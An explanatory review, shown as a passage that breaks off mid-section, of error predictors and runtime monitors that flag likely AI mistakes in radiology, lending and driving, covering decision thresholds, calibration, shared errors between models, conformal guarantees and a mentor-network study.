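# Predicting and correcting AI errors before they cause harm in healthcare, finance and autonomous driving

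## What an error predictor is and how it would trigger a correction

An error predictor is a model that estimates the probability that another AI system's current output is wrong. It runs alongside that system, which is called the base model. When the estimated risk passes a set threshold, the predictor flags the output so that a person or a program can step in before anyone acts on it. Error predictors are a type of runtime monitor, a component that checks a system's inputs, internal state or outputs while the system is running. Researchers have proposed error predictors for hospitals, financial firms and self-driving cars.

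A fully alert 83-year-old patient came to an emergency room after a minor fall. A CT scan of the head showed a very small bleed in the fluid-filled spaces of the brain. A commercial AI product for detecting intracranial hemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) missed it. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* records 11 misses, including this one. The patient spent four days under observation in a neurosurgery unit and went home without a procedure.

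Suppose an error predictor had been running alongside that product. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Stanford. The base model's output is "no hemorrhage". Five other networks, each trained separately to find bleeds, analyze the same scan, and the monitor counts how many agree with the base model. When the base model's output is negative, the monitor signals decreased confidence only if all five networks disagree with it. The radiologist then sets the AI's answer aside, reads the scan by the usual protocol, and corrects the output if they see the bleed. The correction may not improve a patient's outcome, and it might not have helped this patient, who needed only observation and got it.

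Any of these steps can fail. On 138 of the 2,919 scans in the Stanford test, the base model was wrong and all five networks agreed with it, mostly because the bleed was extremely faint or something else in the image closely resembled blood. A tiny bleed like the 83-year-old's could plausibly be missed in the same way.

Han and Zhang (2025) argue in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* that identifying likely errors in advance allows more efficient corrections and guards against catastrophic failures, and they name healthcare, finance and autonomous driving as fields where this matters. Their experiments tested only prediction. A "mentor" network was about 70% accurate at judging whether an image classifier had erred, compared with 50% for guessing, but no experiment changed a classifier's answer or measured an avoided harm. Han and Zhang hope that prediction will lead to correction, but evidence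 for that step has to come from elsewhere.

### Where the error signal comes from

The easiest signal to obtain is the base model's own confidence. A classifier usually ends in a softmax function, which turns its raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and a monitor can flag any output whose top probability is low. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* applies this idea to a brain-bleed detector. Flagging results with a confidence score under 60% would have sent 73 more scans, 2.46% of the total, to a radiologist. According to *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), the top softmax probability remains the standard baseline for predicting failures, but errors made at high confidence still go into use without a warning.

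Engineers can instead train a separate model on the base model's past mistakes. They run the base model on cases with known answers, mark each output right or wrong, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If those cases come only from the base model's training data, the classifier has few mistakes to learn from, and they may be unrepresentative. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) examined a ResNet-34 image classifier that got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, about 0.25%, compared with about 6% of its test images.

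Hospitals cannot inspect the training data or internal calculations of the closed products they buy, but they can run other models on the same scan and check for disagreement, the Stanford signal. This method depends on the models failing on different cases, and the 138 unanimous errors show that they sometimes fail on the same ones.

A monitor can also use rules to check a model's outputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes one that looks for implausible outputs from an object detector, such as a box of abnormal size, a label that flips between video frames or an object that suddenly disappears. Such rules are easy to explain to an auditor, but they catch only the kinds of implausible output that someone anticipated. No rule about the form of the output would have helped the 83-year-old, because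 "no hemorrhage" is a plausible output.

### Unfamiliar inputs and monthly averages

Much of the research on runtime monitoring is about a related task, detecting inputs unlike the training data. Such a detector should flag an input x when it falls outside the distribution that produced the training data, whether or not the base model's output f(x) is correct. An error predictor should flag x exactly when f(x) ≠ Ω(x), where Ω(x) is the true answer.

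A model can be right on unfamiliar data and wrong on familiar data. When Guérin and colleagues brightened test images by a factor of two, the classifier still labelled about 80% of them correctly, so a monitor that rejected them all would have discarded mostly correct answers. They also simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs and counted the classifier's errors that it missed. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector typically missed more than 7% of all errors, because the classifier made those errors on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated.

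Dario and colleagues add a check on whether a system is operating in the conditions engineers designed it for, such as certain weather and locations. A car can be on an approved street in approved weather, in a scene much like its training data, and still misclassify a pedestrian. Only an error predictor is designed to catch that kind of mistake directly.

Tracking average performance is also different from predicting individual errors. Most monitoring of radiology AI still consists of retrospective reviews of small hand-labelled samples, according to Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*. These reviews can show that a product has got worse over time, but a radiologist can't use them to decide whether to believe the result on the screen.

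### Measuring an error predictor

The Stanford counts use the loosest possible threshold, which raises a flag whenever at least one of the five networks disagrees with the base model.

| | Base model wrong | Base model right |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 454 | 848 (false alarms) |
| No flag | 138 (missed errors) | 1,479 |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of wrong outputs that the monitor flags (454 of 592, or 77%). Specificity is the share of correct outputs that it leaves unflagged (1,479 of 2,327, or 64%). Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are actually wrong (454 of 1,302, or 35%). At this threshold, the monitor flags 45% of all scans, and about two-thirds of those flags are false alarms, which is presumably why the researchers chose stricter thresholds for actual advice to radiologists.

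Most of the errors were dangerous, since 532 of the 592 were hemorrhages that the product missed, and 117 of those were not flagged. These counts are based on reading "positive" and "negative" in the paper's breakdown as the base model's output, the only reading that matches the paper's total of 1,315 scans with hemorrhage.

These percentages also depend on the test set. Here, 45% of the scans showed a bleed, and 20% of the base model's outputs were wrong (the base error rate). A recent count at the researchers' own hospital found bleeds in about 17% of scans. Precision generally falls as errors become rarer, even if recall and specificity stay the same.

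Recall, specificity and precision all describe a single threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises every threshold at once. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It measures ranking only. Halving every risk score would leave AUROC unchanged, yet a stated risk of 20% would now mean a real risk of 40%. Calibration is the match between stated and observed frequencies: of the outputs given a 20% risk, 20% should turn out wrong. Anyone who wants to weigh the risk of an error against the cost of checking needs calibration as well as good ranking. (The Stanford agreement level is not a probability in this sense. Three networks out of five agreeing does not mean a 40% chance of error.)

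Distribution shift, a difference between training data and the data a model receives in use, can make all of these figures unreliable, and it can affect both the error predictor and the base model. Fang and colleagues trained their networks on scans, 41% of which showed bleeds. When they simulated a setting where only 5% of scans showed bleeds, small networks trained on a twentieth of the data detected errors better than large networks trained on all of it. They suspect that the large networks had fitted the mix of scans in the training data too closely.

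### What can happen after a flag

The most ambitious response is to change the output automatically. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) does this for images of skin lesions. The base model assigns probabilities to seven diagnoses, some benign and some malignant, and an error detector uses these probabilities to predict whether the top diagnosis is wrong. If so, another classifier predicts whether the model has mistaken a benign lesion for a malignant one or the reverse. If it predicts such a mistake, the system switches to the most probable diagnosis in the other category.

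Confusions between benign and malignant fell from 220 to 145, a 34% drop that the paper presents as a gain in safety. The whole drop came from benign lesions labelled malignant, which fell from 153 to 75, while cancers labelled benign rose from 67 to 70. If a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary biopsy, the correction made the worse error slightly more common. On prostate tissue, the same method reduced missed cancers from 136 to 115, even though its error detector scored only 0.09 on a correlation scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

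*Fibres of Failure* (Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson, 2018) grouped a digit classifier's mistakes into recurring types and overrode any output that resembled one of them. This raised accuracy on corrupted digits from 41% to 60%. The researchers corrupted the test digits in the same way as the digits used to find the types, so the result applies only to familiar kinds of failure.

Deferral hands the flagged case to a person or another system, so its value depends on how well the recipient judges the case. When Fang and colleagues estimated the benefit of their monitor, they assumed that radiologists would always label a flagged scan correctly, but radiologists sometimes miss hemorrhages. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 emergency scans with 176 confirmed hemorrhages. The algorithms detected 24 hemorrhages that the first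 reader had missed, and the second reader had also missed eight of those.

A fallback is a simpler, safer action, such as stopping the car or blocking a trade. Its advantage over the other two responses is that nobody needs to know the right answer, only that the current one is suspect. The fallback still has to be safe in context, since a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new hazard. In an abstention, the system returns no output. A monitor that rejected everything would be perfectly safe but useless, because needless fallbacks and abstentions reduce the system's readiness to do its job, which engineers call availability.

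### Time, truth and who can act

The best response to a flag depends largely on lead time, the interval between the flag and the last moment when someone or something can prevent the harm. Lead time is shortest in driving. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres every second, and a passenger or remote operator can hardly grasp a scene in that time, let alone take over. The car itself must therefore carry out the correction, and the difficulty is having a safe manoeuvre ready. Computation need not add much delay (the skin-lesion pipeline added 0.1 milliseconds per image). A collision reveals the error at once, but if the car misreads an object and happens not to hit it, the error may never be recorded unless someone reviews the footage.

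Hospitals usually have more time to correct an error. A scan may wait in a queue before a radiologist reads it, and a flag can arrive during that wait. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* notes that delays are more frequent on night shifts and at busy times. The person who receives the flag has the training and authority to overrule the AI. The radiologist's report then provides a provisional check on the AI's answer fairly soon, though a bleed that everyone missed may be discovered only if the patient gets worse.

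In finance, the time available to stop an error varies widely. An automated order can execute in a fraction of a second, so only another program can block it, while a loan application can wait days for an underwriter. Market prices quickly reveal whether a forecast was wrong, but a loan default may take years to appear, and the lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. An error predictor learns from known mistakes, so in lending its training examples arrive late and include no wrongful rejections.

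### Earlier forms of the idea

The idea that a classifier should sometimes decline to answer is decades old. C. K. Chow published on optimal character recognition in 1957 and on the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970, and *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) still cites both papers. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field that grew from this work. It distinguishes rejection for ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right answer from the features it has, from rejection for novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data. A designer can build the rejecting component into the model, apply it to the model's output, or place it in front of the model as an independent filter. The last two options suit a hospital or bank that wants to add a monitor to a product it already owns.

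Deep learning researchers returned to the question in a simpler form. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the top softmax probability as a baseline for detecting misclassified examples. Also in 2016, in robotics, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues trained a model to predict, directly from sensor data, when a small drone's vision system would fail, so that the drone could take preventive measures during outdoor flight (*Introspective Perception*). Many later studies of error predictors do not connect prediction to action in this way. Other researchers then trained dedicated networks to estimate correctness, such as ConfidNet, which reads the features in a classifier's second-to-last layer (*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, 2026).

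In 2022 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues introduced the assessor, an external model that predicts how well another system will do on a particular case. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) defines the assessor's task as estimating p(v | s, i), the probability of a result v given a system s and an instance i. The result can be correctness or another measure, such as the safety of a self-driving car on a specific journey. Because an assessor can work from the input alone, it can give a warning before the base model runs, which leaves the most time to act. The approach has since spread to language models. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) reports that one small assessor made it possible to reject almost half of the failures before running much larger models.

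## Theory: when a warning is worth acting on

Rejecting half of a model's failures helps only if those cases then turn out better than they otherwise would have. The value of a warning therefore depends on its accuracy, the resources needed to act on it, the chance that acting corrects the error, and the harm acting does when the output was already right.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, and L the loss if a wrong output goes uncorrected. Acting on a warning always uses resources worth c, such as a radiologist's time. It corrects a wrong output with probability r, but does harm d if the output was right, for example when a car brakes unnecessarily or a doctor abandons a correct diagnosis.

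Leaving the output alone has an expected cost of pL. Acting has an expected cost of c + p(1 − r)L + (1 − p)d, which adds up the price of the action, the losses from errors that survive it and the harm to correct outputs. Acting is cheaper when

p > (c + d) / (rL + d).

Take L = 100, c = 1 and d = 5. If acting repairs 80% of errors, the threshold is 6/85, or about 7%; if it repairs only 30%, the threshold is 6/35, or about 17%. An output with a 10% risk of error is therefore worth acting on in a workplace with the higher repair rate but not in one with the lower rate, even if both use the same predictor. If acting repairs fewer than 1% of errors, the threshold rises above 100% and no flag is worth acting on. A study that measures only prediction can estimate p, but not r or d.

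This rule generalises one that Chow derived for pattern recognition in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out the usual version, which assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right answer and c to a rejection. The best policy is to reject whenever the probability of error exceeds c. The formula above gives the same result when L = 1, r = 1 and d = 0. Chow's c therefore has to cover everything that happens after a rejection, including mistakes by whoever takes over the case, which the formula above shows explicitly by keeping r and d separate.

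With two classes, Chow's rule rejects a case when the probability of either class lies between c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system answers only if it is more than 80% sure. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. But an inexact estimate leads to the same decision if it falls on the correct side of the threshold, so mistaking 96% for 88% makes no difference in the 80% example. A predictor meant to trigger action at 7% therefore has to be reliable around 7%, and good calibration around 50% doesn't help.

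### What a flag means when errors are rare

Many monitors flag outputs without giving a probability of error. The best estimate of p for a flagged output is then the monitor's precision, which depends heavily on the base error rate.

Suppose a monitor has 70% recall and 70% specificity, and the base model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The monitor flags 35 of the 50 errors, but it also raises 285 false alarms by flagging 30% of the 950 correct outputs. Only 35 of its 320 flags fall on real errors, a precision of 11%. If 240 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, the same monitor raises 168 true flags and 228 false alarms, a precision of 42%.

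An 11% precision clears the 7% threshold but not the 17% one. The outputs without a flag matter too, because some of them are also wrong:

| Base error rate | Wrong among flagged | Wrong among unflagged | Best policy if acting repairs 80% | Best policy if acting repairs 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 2% | Act on flags | Ignore flags |
| 24% | 42% | 12% | Act on every output | Act on flags |

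A monitor is useful when the action threshold lies between the risk for flagged outputs and the risk for unflagged ones, so that a flag changes what people should do. In the top row, with an 80% repair rate, acting on the 320 flags gains 1,055 units compared with doing nothing, although 89% of the flags are false. Acting on all 1,000 outputs would lose 1,750. With a 30% repair rate, acting on the flags loses 695. In the bottom row, with an 80% repair rate, even unflagged outputs are risky enough to check, so a hospital would do worse by checking only the flagged outputs than by checking all of them.

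These calculations treat c and r as fixed, but people can handle only a limited number of flagged cases, and many false alarms may raise c and lower r. Precision is also an average. If flags are right 11% of the time overall, the highest-scoring ones might be right 30% of the time and the lowest-scoring ones 3%, so only some would be worth acting on. If a monitor's scores are calibrated, its user can apply the threshold to each output separately.

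*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines three engineering measures of this trade-off: safety gain (the improvement a monitor brings), residual hazard (the danger that remains) and availability cost (the useful operation lost). Dario and colleagues applied these measures to a vision system for landing aircraft, whose object detector made errors on about 20% of images. Two monitors, one for operating conditions and one for unfamiliar inputs, together cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.127, at an availability cost of 0.275. Using them is worthwhile only if an uncaught error is nearly four times as bad as a lost output.

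### How close a monitor can come to perfect

At a fixed base error rate, precision improves only if the predictor gets better at separating wrong outputs from right ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far real systems fall short of a perfect ranker, which would accept every correct answer before any wrong one. If the base model is right 95% of the time, a perfect ranker could accept 95% of the outputs without error and hold back the rest.

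The shortfall is at most the sum of five terms. The first comes from ambiguous inputs, on which even the best possible rule sometimes errs. The second arises if the base model is too simple for the task, and the third if the scores put risky cases ahead of safe ones. The fourth is noise from a finite test sample, and the fifth covers imperfect training and distribution shift. Only the first term is irreducible, and only for a system that sees the same inputs.

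Recalibration does little to reduce this shortfall. Most methods change the scores but not their order, so a system that accepts a fixed share of cases still accepts the same ones. In tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant before the softmax, improved calibration but left the shortfall largely unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced it most.

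This result holds for a fixed share of accepted cases, and the analysis weights all errors equally. A user who sets a threshold based on the consequences of each decision still needs calibrated scores.

### The objection that one should improve the model instead

If a second model can tell that the first is wrong, it seems odd to leave the first one as it is. The argument is easiest to see with two classes. Suppose a lender's model predicts that an applicant will repay, and a reliable error predictor gives that answer a 60% chance of being wrong. Default is then the better prediction. Flipping every such answer produces a more accurate classifier, and once the developer has built it, no output has an error probability above one half. (With seven possible diagnoses, an answer that is 60% likely to be wrong may still be the best one available.)

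In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version. A model's predicted probabilities imply an estimate of its expected loss. If it gives an event a probability of q, the implied expected squared error is q(1 − q). They ask when a separate loss predictor can beat this estimate. The answer involves multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies within many subgroups as well as overall.

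A model might give every borrower a 10% risk of default when the true risk is 30% for the fifth of borrowers who are self-employed and 5% for everyone else. The model is calibrated on average. Its probabilities imply an expected squared error of 0.09 for each borrower, which matches the overall average. But the true expected error is 0.25 for the self-employed and 0.05 for the others, and a loss predictor that uses employment status can learn this difference. The developer could use the same information to correct the model's probabilities.

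Gollakota and colleagues show that any loss predictor that beats the model's own estimate of its loss by α, measured in squared error, reveals a multicalibration fault of at least α/2, which the developer can use to improve the model. Conversely, a suitable fault of size β makes possible a loss predictor with an advantage of at least β². When the model predicts exactly one half, the squared error is 0.25 whatever the outcome, so loss prediction cannot reveal a fault there.

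They also tested the relationship on two public datasets, one on credit default and one on bank marketing. The worse a base model's calibration across subgroups, the more the loss predictors gained. A neural loss predictor gained almost nothing over logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated.

The theorem is a strong argument against a monitor that sees only what the base model sees, at least where the developer can still retrain that model. Such a monitor either adds nothing or reveals a fault in the base model that the developer could fix. Flags can still be useful, however. In the lending example, the improved model estimates a 30% risk of default for self-employed applicants. Repayment is still more likely, so the model still predicts it, but 30% is well above both action thresholds. Many outputs are worth questioning even when they are the best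 available guess, because a missed error usually does more harm than a check. The improved model's own probability can serve as the error predictor.

A separate monitor is easier to justify when it has information the model lacks. Gollakota and colleagues describe an X-ray model trained on data from several hospitals. One hospital may also have the patient's history and a doctor's observations, which the model never saw. *A Characterization of Prediction Errors* (Meek, 2016) explains why retraining cannot always replace such information. Adding the right training example fixes some errors, and correcting a bad label or using a better learning algorithm fixes others. But if two cases look identical in the features the model receives, retraining on those features cannot teach it to tell them apart. A monitor limited to the same features will also fail on them.

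The hospital usually can't alter the X-ray model it bought to make it use the patient's history, and even a model's owner may find retraining too expensive. *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) proposes small correctors for this situation, which learn from dozens or hundreds of labelled errors while the large model stays unchanged.

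A flag can also hand the case to a person. A doctor who takes over can examine the patient and correct the error using knowledge that neither the base model nor the monitor has. This raises r in the formula, and it can justify a monitor that could never have improved the base model on its own.

### Errors that the monitor shares with the model

The share of outputs that are wrong and go unnoticed is the base model's error rate multiplied by the chance that the monitor gives no warning when the base model is wrong. That chance has to be measured on the base model's own errors, because a monitor that performs well on other cases may perform much worse on these.

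Suppose a base model answers yes-or-no questions with a 10% error rate, and a second model with a 5% error rate checks it by flagging every disagreement. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of questions, so the checker misses one in twenty of the base model's errors. If the checker errs only on questions the base model also gets wrong, both are wrong on 5% of questions, so the checker misses half of the base model's errors despite having the same accuracy.

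Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, from which these error rates come, give a formula for the cases in between. If the error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the probability that both models are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With a correlation of 0.3, the example gives about 2.5%, five times the figure for independent errors.

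Choosing a checker from a different developer may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight language models on claims with known answers, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one method of reading the activations, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs. The checker's accuracy mattered at least as much as its independence, so a hospital or bank would do better to measure how often both models are wrong together than to assume that models from different suppliers make different mistakes.

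According to *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), models can share errors because they learned from similar data or because developers adapted them from the same foundation model, whose defects they inherit. Hard cases may also cause shared errors, as with the faint brain bleeds that all of Stanford's networks missed. In language models, difficulty does not seem to be the main cause. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that the similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions.

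*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models from different companies over 568 questions. Earlier work reported correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of the models' correlation must come from events no forecaster could have foreseen, so it overstates how many avoidable mistakes they share.

Measuring shared errors normally requires known answers. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoided this requirement by asking both models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must have made a shared error, whichever claim is true. Counting these cases gives only a minimum, because the method can't detect when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

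According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the industrial standard IEC 61508 requires a component and its monitor to be sufficiently independent, and engineers must look for causes that could make both fail together. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) includes in its safety formula the chance that a failure is detected and an allowance for use outside the intended conditions.

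Even a monitor with its own sensor can become less effective when the base model improves. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) paired a machine-learning driver in a simulator with an emergency-braking monitor. The monitor used lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the driver had no lidar. They saved a copy of the driver at five stages of training, ran each copy through 2,400 scenarios, and replayed its crashes with the monitor switched on.

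In normal traffic, further training cut the driver's own crash rate from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometre. The share of crashes that the monitor prevented fell from 76% to 57%, because the driver had learned to avoid the kinds of crash that the monitor was good at stopping. As a result, the crash rate with the monitor rose slightly, from 0.120 to 0.125 per kilometre. With twice as many vehicles on the road, further training made the driver crash 26% less often by itself but 18% more often with the monitor. Anyone who assumed that the monitor still worked as well as before would have underestimated the final crash rate by 39%.

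The simulated car was far more dangerous than any real one, and the setup did not allow false alarms to cause accidents, so the sizes of these effects are a poor guide to real roads. The experiment shows, however, that improving a model can make the monitored system worse. A monitor's recall depends on the base model it is paired with, so engineers need to measure it again after every update to that model.

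### What statistical guarantees cover

Several methods set a monitor's threshold with a mathematical guarantee on its error rate. Conformal risk control is one of the most widely applicable, since it works with any score and assumes nothing about the shape of the data. *CARE* (2026) restates the theorem and applies the method to medical summaries. The user collects n labelled cases, defines a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, and picks the least strict threshold at which (total loss + 1)/(n + 1) is at most a target α. The expected loss on the next case is then at most α.

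*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to control a monitor's false alarms. With 99 correct outputs for calibration and a target of 5%, the monitor may raise at most four false alarms among them, since (4 + 1)/100 = 5%. Limiting missed errors instead requires labelled errors, which are scarce. With n labelled errors, the same calculation gives at least 1/(n + 1), which is above 5% when n is below 19, so no threshold meets the target. If 5% of outputs are wrong, finding 19 errors means checking about 380 outputs.

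The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a hospital could by chance draw an unrepresentative set and exceed its target risk. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stronger version, which keeps the risk below the target for all but a chosen fraction of calibration sets, say 10%. This version requires a more cautious threshold and usually a larger calibration set.

Neither version makes a poor signal useful. Schirmer and colleagues monitored a language model's solutions to mathematics problems with two scores. At a false-alarm target of about 30%, a separate model trained to check reasoning steps caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while the language model's own word probabilities caught about half. The earlier example also had a 30% false-alarm rate, and 89% of its flags were false, so a monitor can meet its guarantee and still raise flags that aren't worth acting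 on.

Tyukin and colleagues derive minimum probabilities that a corrector accepts a base model's right answers and rejects its wrong ones, with no assumption about how the data are distributed. For each class that the model can output, the corrector reduces the model's internal features to a single number and rejects the answer if that number falls below a cutoff. The cutoff is set so that a chosen share of known errors falls below it. The bounds tighten as known errors accumulate. In a test on photographs of broken Roman pottery, the upper bound on the share of errors wrongly accepted was 9% for a class with 1,562 known errors and 46% for a class with 45.

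On new photographs, the corrector exceeded the bound in two of the five classes. It wrongly accepted 7 of 12 errors (58%) against a bound of 39%, and 11 of 15 (73%) against a bound of 46%. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to the small numbers. That may be the reason, but they also used the same data to choose the projection and set the cutoff, which the theorem does not allow. The corrector rejected the base model's answers for 730 of the 887 new photographs. About 69% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with roughly 42% of the base model's answers for all 887.

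### When new cases differ from the calibration data

All of these guarantees require new cases to resemble the calibration cases statistically. Tyukin and colleagues assume that both are drawn independently from the same distribution. Conformal risk control needs only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. A new scanner, a recession or an update to the base model can break either assumption.

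*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) isolates the effect with artificial data from six groups that differ in their base rates and scores. The certified rules were allowed to exceed their risk limit in 10% of trials. They exceeded it in at most 1% when the calibration and test data were random mixtures of all six groups, but in 9% to 30%, depending on the limit, when they were calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three. The mathematics was sound, but it did not apply when the test groups differed from the calibration groups. Rabanser and Papernot found a similar decline on real data. When they tested a cancer detector on images from a different hospital system, holding back the least confident answers was less effective at isolating the easy cases.

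If the user knows how the new data differ from the calibration data, they can restore a guarantee by giving more weight to calibration cases that are common in the new setting and less to those that are rare there. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves such a guarantee, which holds continuously as calibration data accumulate, but it assumes the correct weights are known. In practice someone has to estimate them, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that a full guarantee would then also have to account for the estimation error. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) claims no protection against shift and reports its test on shifted images only as a stress test.

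Another approach adds the shift to the bound. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) limits a monitor's rate of missed alarms to the sum of the target rate, a small term that shrinks as calibration data grow, and the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment conditions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two conditions assign to any one event. With a target of 5% and a distance of 0.4, the monitor could miss more than 45% of failures without violating the bound. The distance is also hard to estimate before enough failures have occurred in the new setting.

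*Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes from earlier hardness results that, when the form of a shift is unknown, a guarantee must either assume some structure in the change or give up on acting in every case. A system that can abstain can take the second option by declining cases for which its old data offer no support. Some methods also test the new data as a whole and reject all of it if it looks too different. Both approaches reduce errors by handling fewer cases, so a hospital with a new scanner might find that its monitor passes very few scans until someone has labelled enough new ones to recalibrate it.

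## Experiments on image classifiers

Most controlled tests of error predictors use image classifiers, because researchers know the right answer for every test image and can corrupt images however they like. Han and Zhang's mentor study is the most complete attempt to train a separate network to predict a classifier's errors. Its results look different when compared with the simplest alternative, the classifier's own confidence.

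### How the mentor works

Han and Zhang call the base model the mentee and the error predictor the mentor. They train the mentee as an ordinary classifier and then freeze it, so training the mentor can't change the mentee's answers. The mentor receives the same image and predicts whether the mentee will label it correctly. Like an assessor, it works from the input alone.

The mentor's main network extracts features from the image and feeds them into two branches. One branch imitates the mentee by estimating the scores that the mentee would give to every class. The other outputs q, the estimated probability that the mentee is right. During training, an imitation loss L_d penalises differences between the two sets of class scores, and a logistic loss penalises wrong verdicts:

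L_r = −[c log q + (1 − c) log(1 − q)],

where c is 1 if the mentee was right and 0 if it was wrong. The first version of the paper simply adds the two losses together, while the final version changes their relative weight as training proceeds. The imitation branch gives the mentor more to learn from than a bare right or wrong. If the mentee labels a dog as a cat, its scores also show whether "dog" came a close second.

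The experiments use three public image datasets: CIFAR-100, its ten-class counterpart CIFAR-10, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A mentee built on ResNet50, a standard image network, correctly classifies 97%, 85% and 76% of their ordinary test images. For each dataset, Han and Zhang test the mentor on nine sets of images. One set is ordinary, four have mild corruptions (noise, blur, spatter and oversaturated colour), and four have small pixel changes calculated to make the mentee fail.

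A mentor's score on each set is the average of its accuracy on images that the mentee got right and its accuracy on images that the mentee got wrong. This stops a mentor from scoring well by always predicting "right". The overall score is the average over all nine sets, and guessing scores 50%.

### What the mentor needs to learn

Mentors learned most from the deliberately altered images. Han and Zhang's explanation is that a small, calculated change moves an image close to the mentee's decision boundary, the line between one label and another, so the mentor can learn from these images where the boundary lies. Stronger changes removed the benefit. On CIFAR-10, a mentor trained on the mildest alterations averaged 74.3% accuracy, while one trained on the strongest averaged 49.7%, no better than guessing. A strong alteration may also leave the mentee with so few correct answers that the mentor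 learns to recognise the alteration itself.

Adding ordinary and noisy images to the mildly altered ones tripled the training data but raised accuracy only from 74.3% to 77.5%. Training on all nine kinds of image brought it to 78.4%.

The mentor's design also affected its accuracy. In the first version of the paper, mentors built on a vision transformer (ViT), a newer type of image network, reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on altered images, compared with 64% for mentors built on ResNet50. Removing the imitation branch cut accuracy from 78.0% to 58.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 77.0% to 71.9% on ImageNet. Most of the benefit came from knowing which label the mentee chose. A mentor that learned to match only the label, without the full scores, reached 77.0% on CIFAR-10.

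Han and Zhang combined the best choices in a mentor they call SuperMentor, a ViT trained only on mildly altered images. Its reported accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.0% in the first version of the paper to 70.4% in the final version. The first version's abstract gave 78%, which was the accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Overlap between training and test images could explain much of the fall. In the first version, all nine sets came from the same photographs, and Han and Zhang split each set according to the mentee's results on it. A mentor could therefore have trained on an altered copy of a photograph and been tested on the original. The scores fit this explanation. On ImageNet, the first SuperMentor did worse on new images with the alteration it had trained on (72.3%) than on ordinary images (78.9%). One would expect the reverse, and the final SuperMentor does do best on the alteration it trained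 on.

### Comparison with plain confidence

The final version compares SuperMentor with several other methods. Plain confidence is the softmax baseline described earlier, with a fixed cutoff. ConfidNet is a small network that estimates the probability the classifier gives to the true class. TrustScore checks whether the image's nearest neighbours among known examples agree with the classifier's label. Steep Slope Loss, the strongest learned alternative, uses a specially shaped loss function to train a network to assess trustworthiness.

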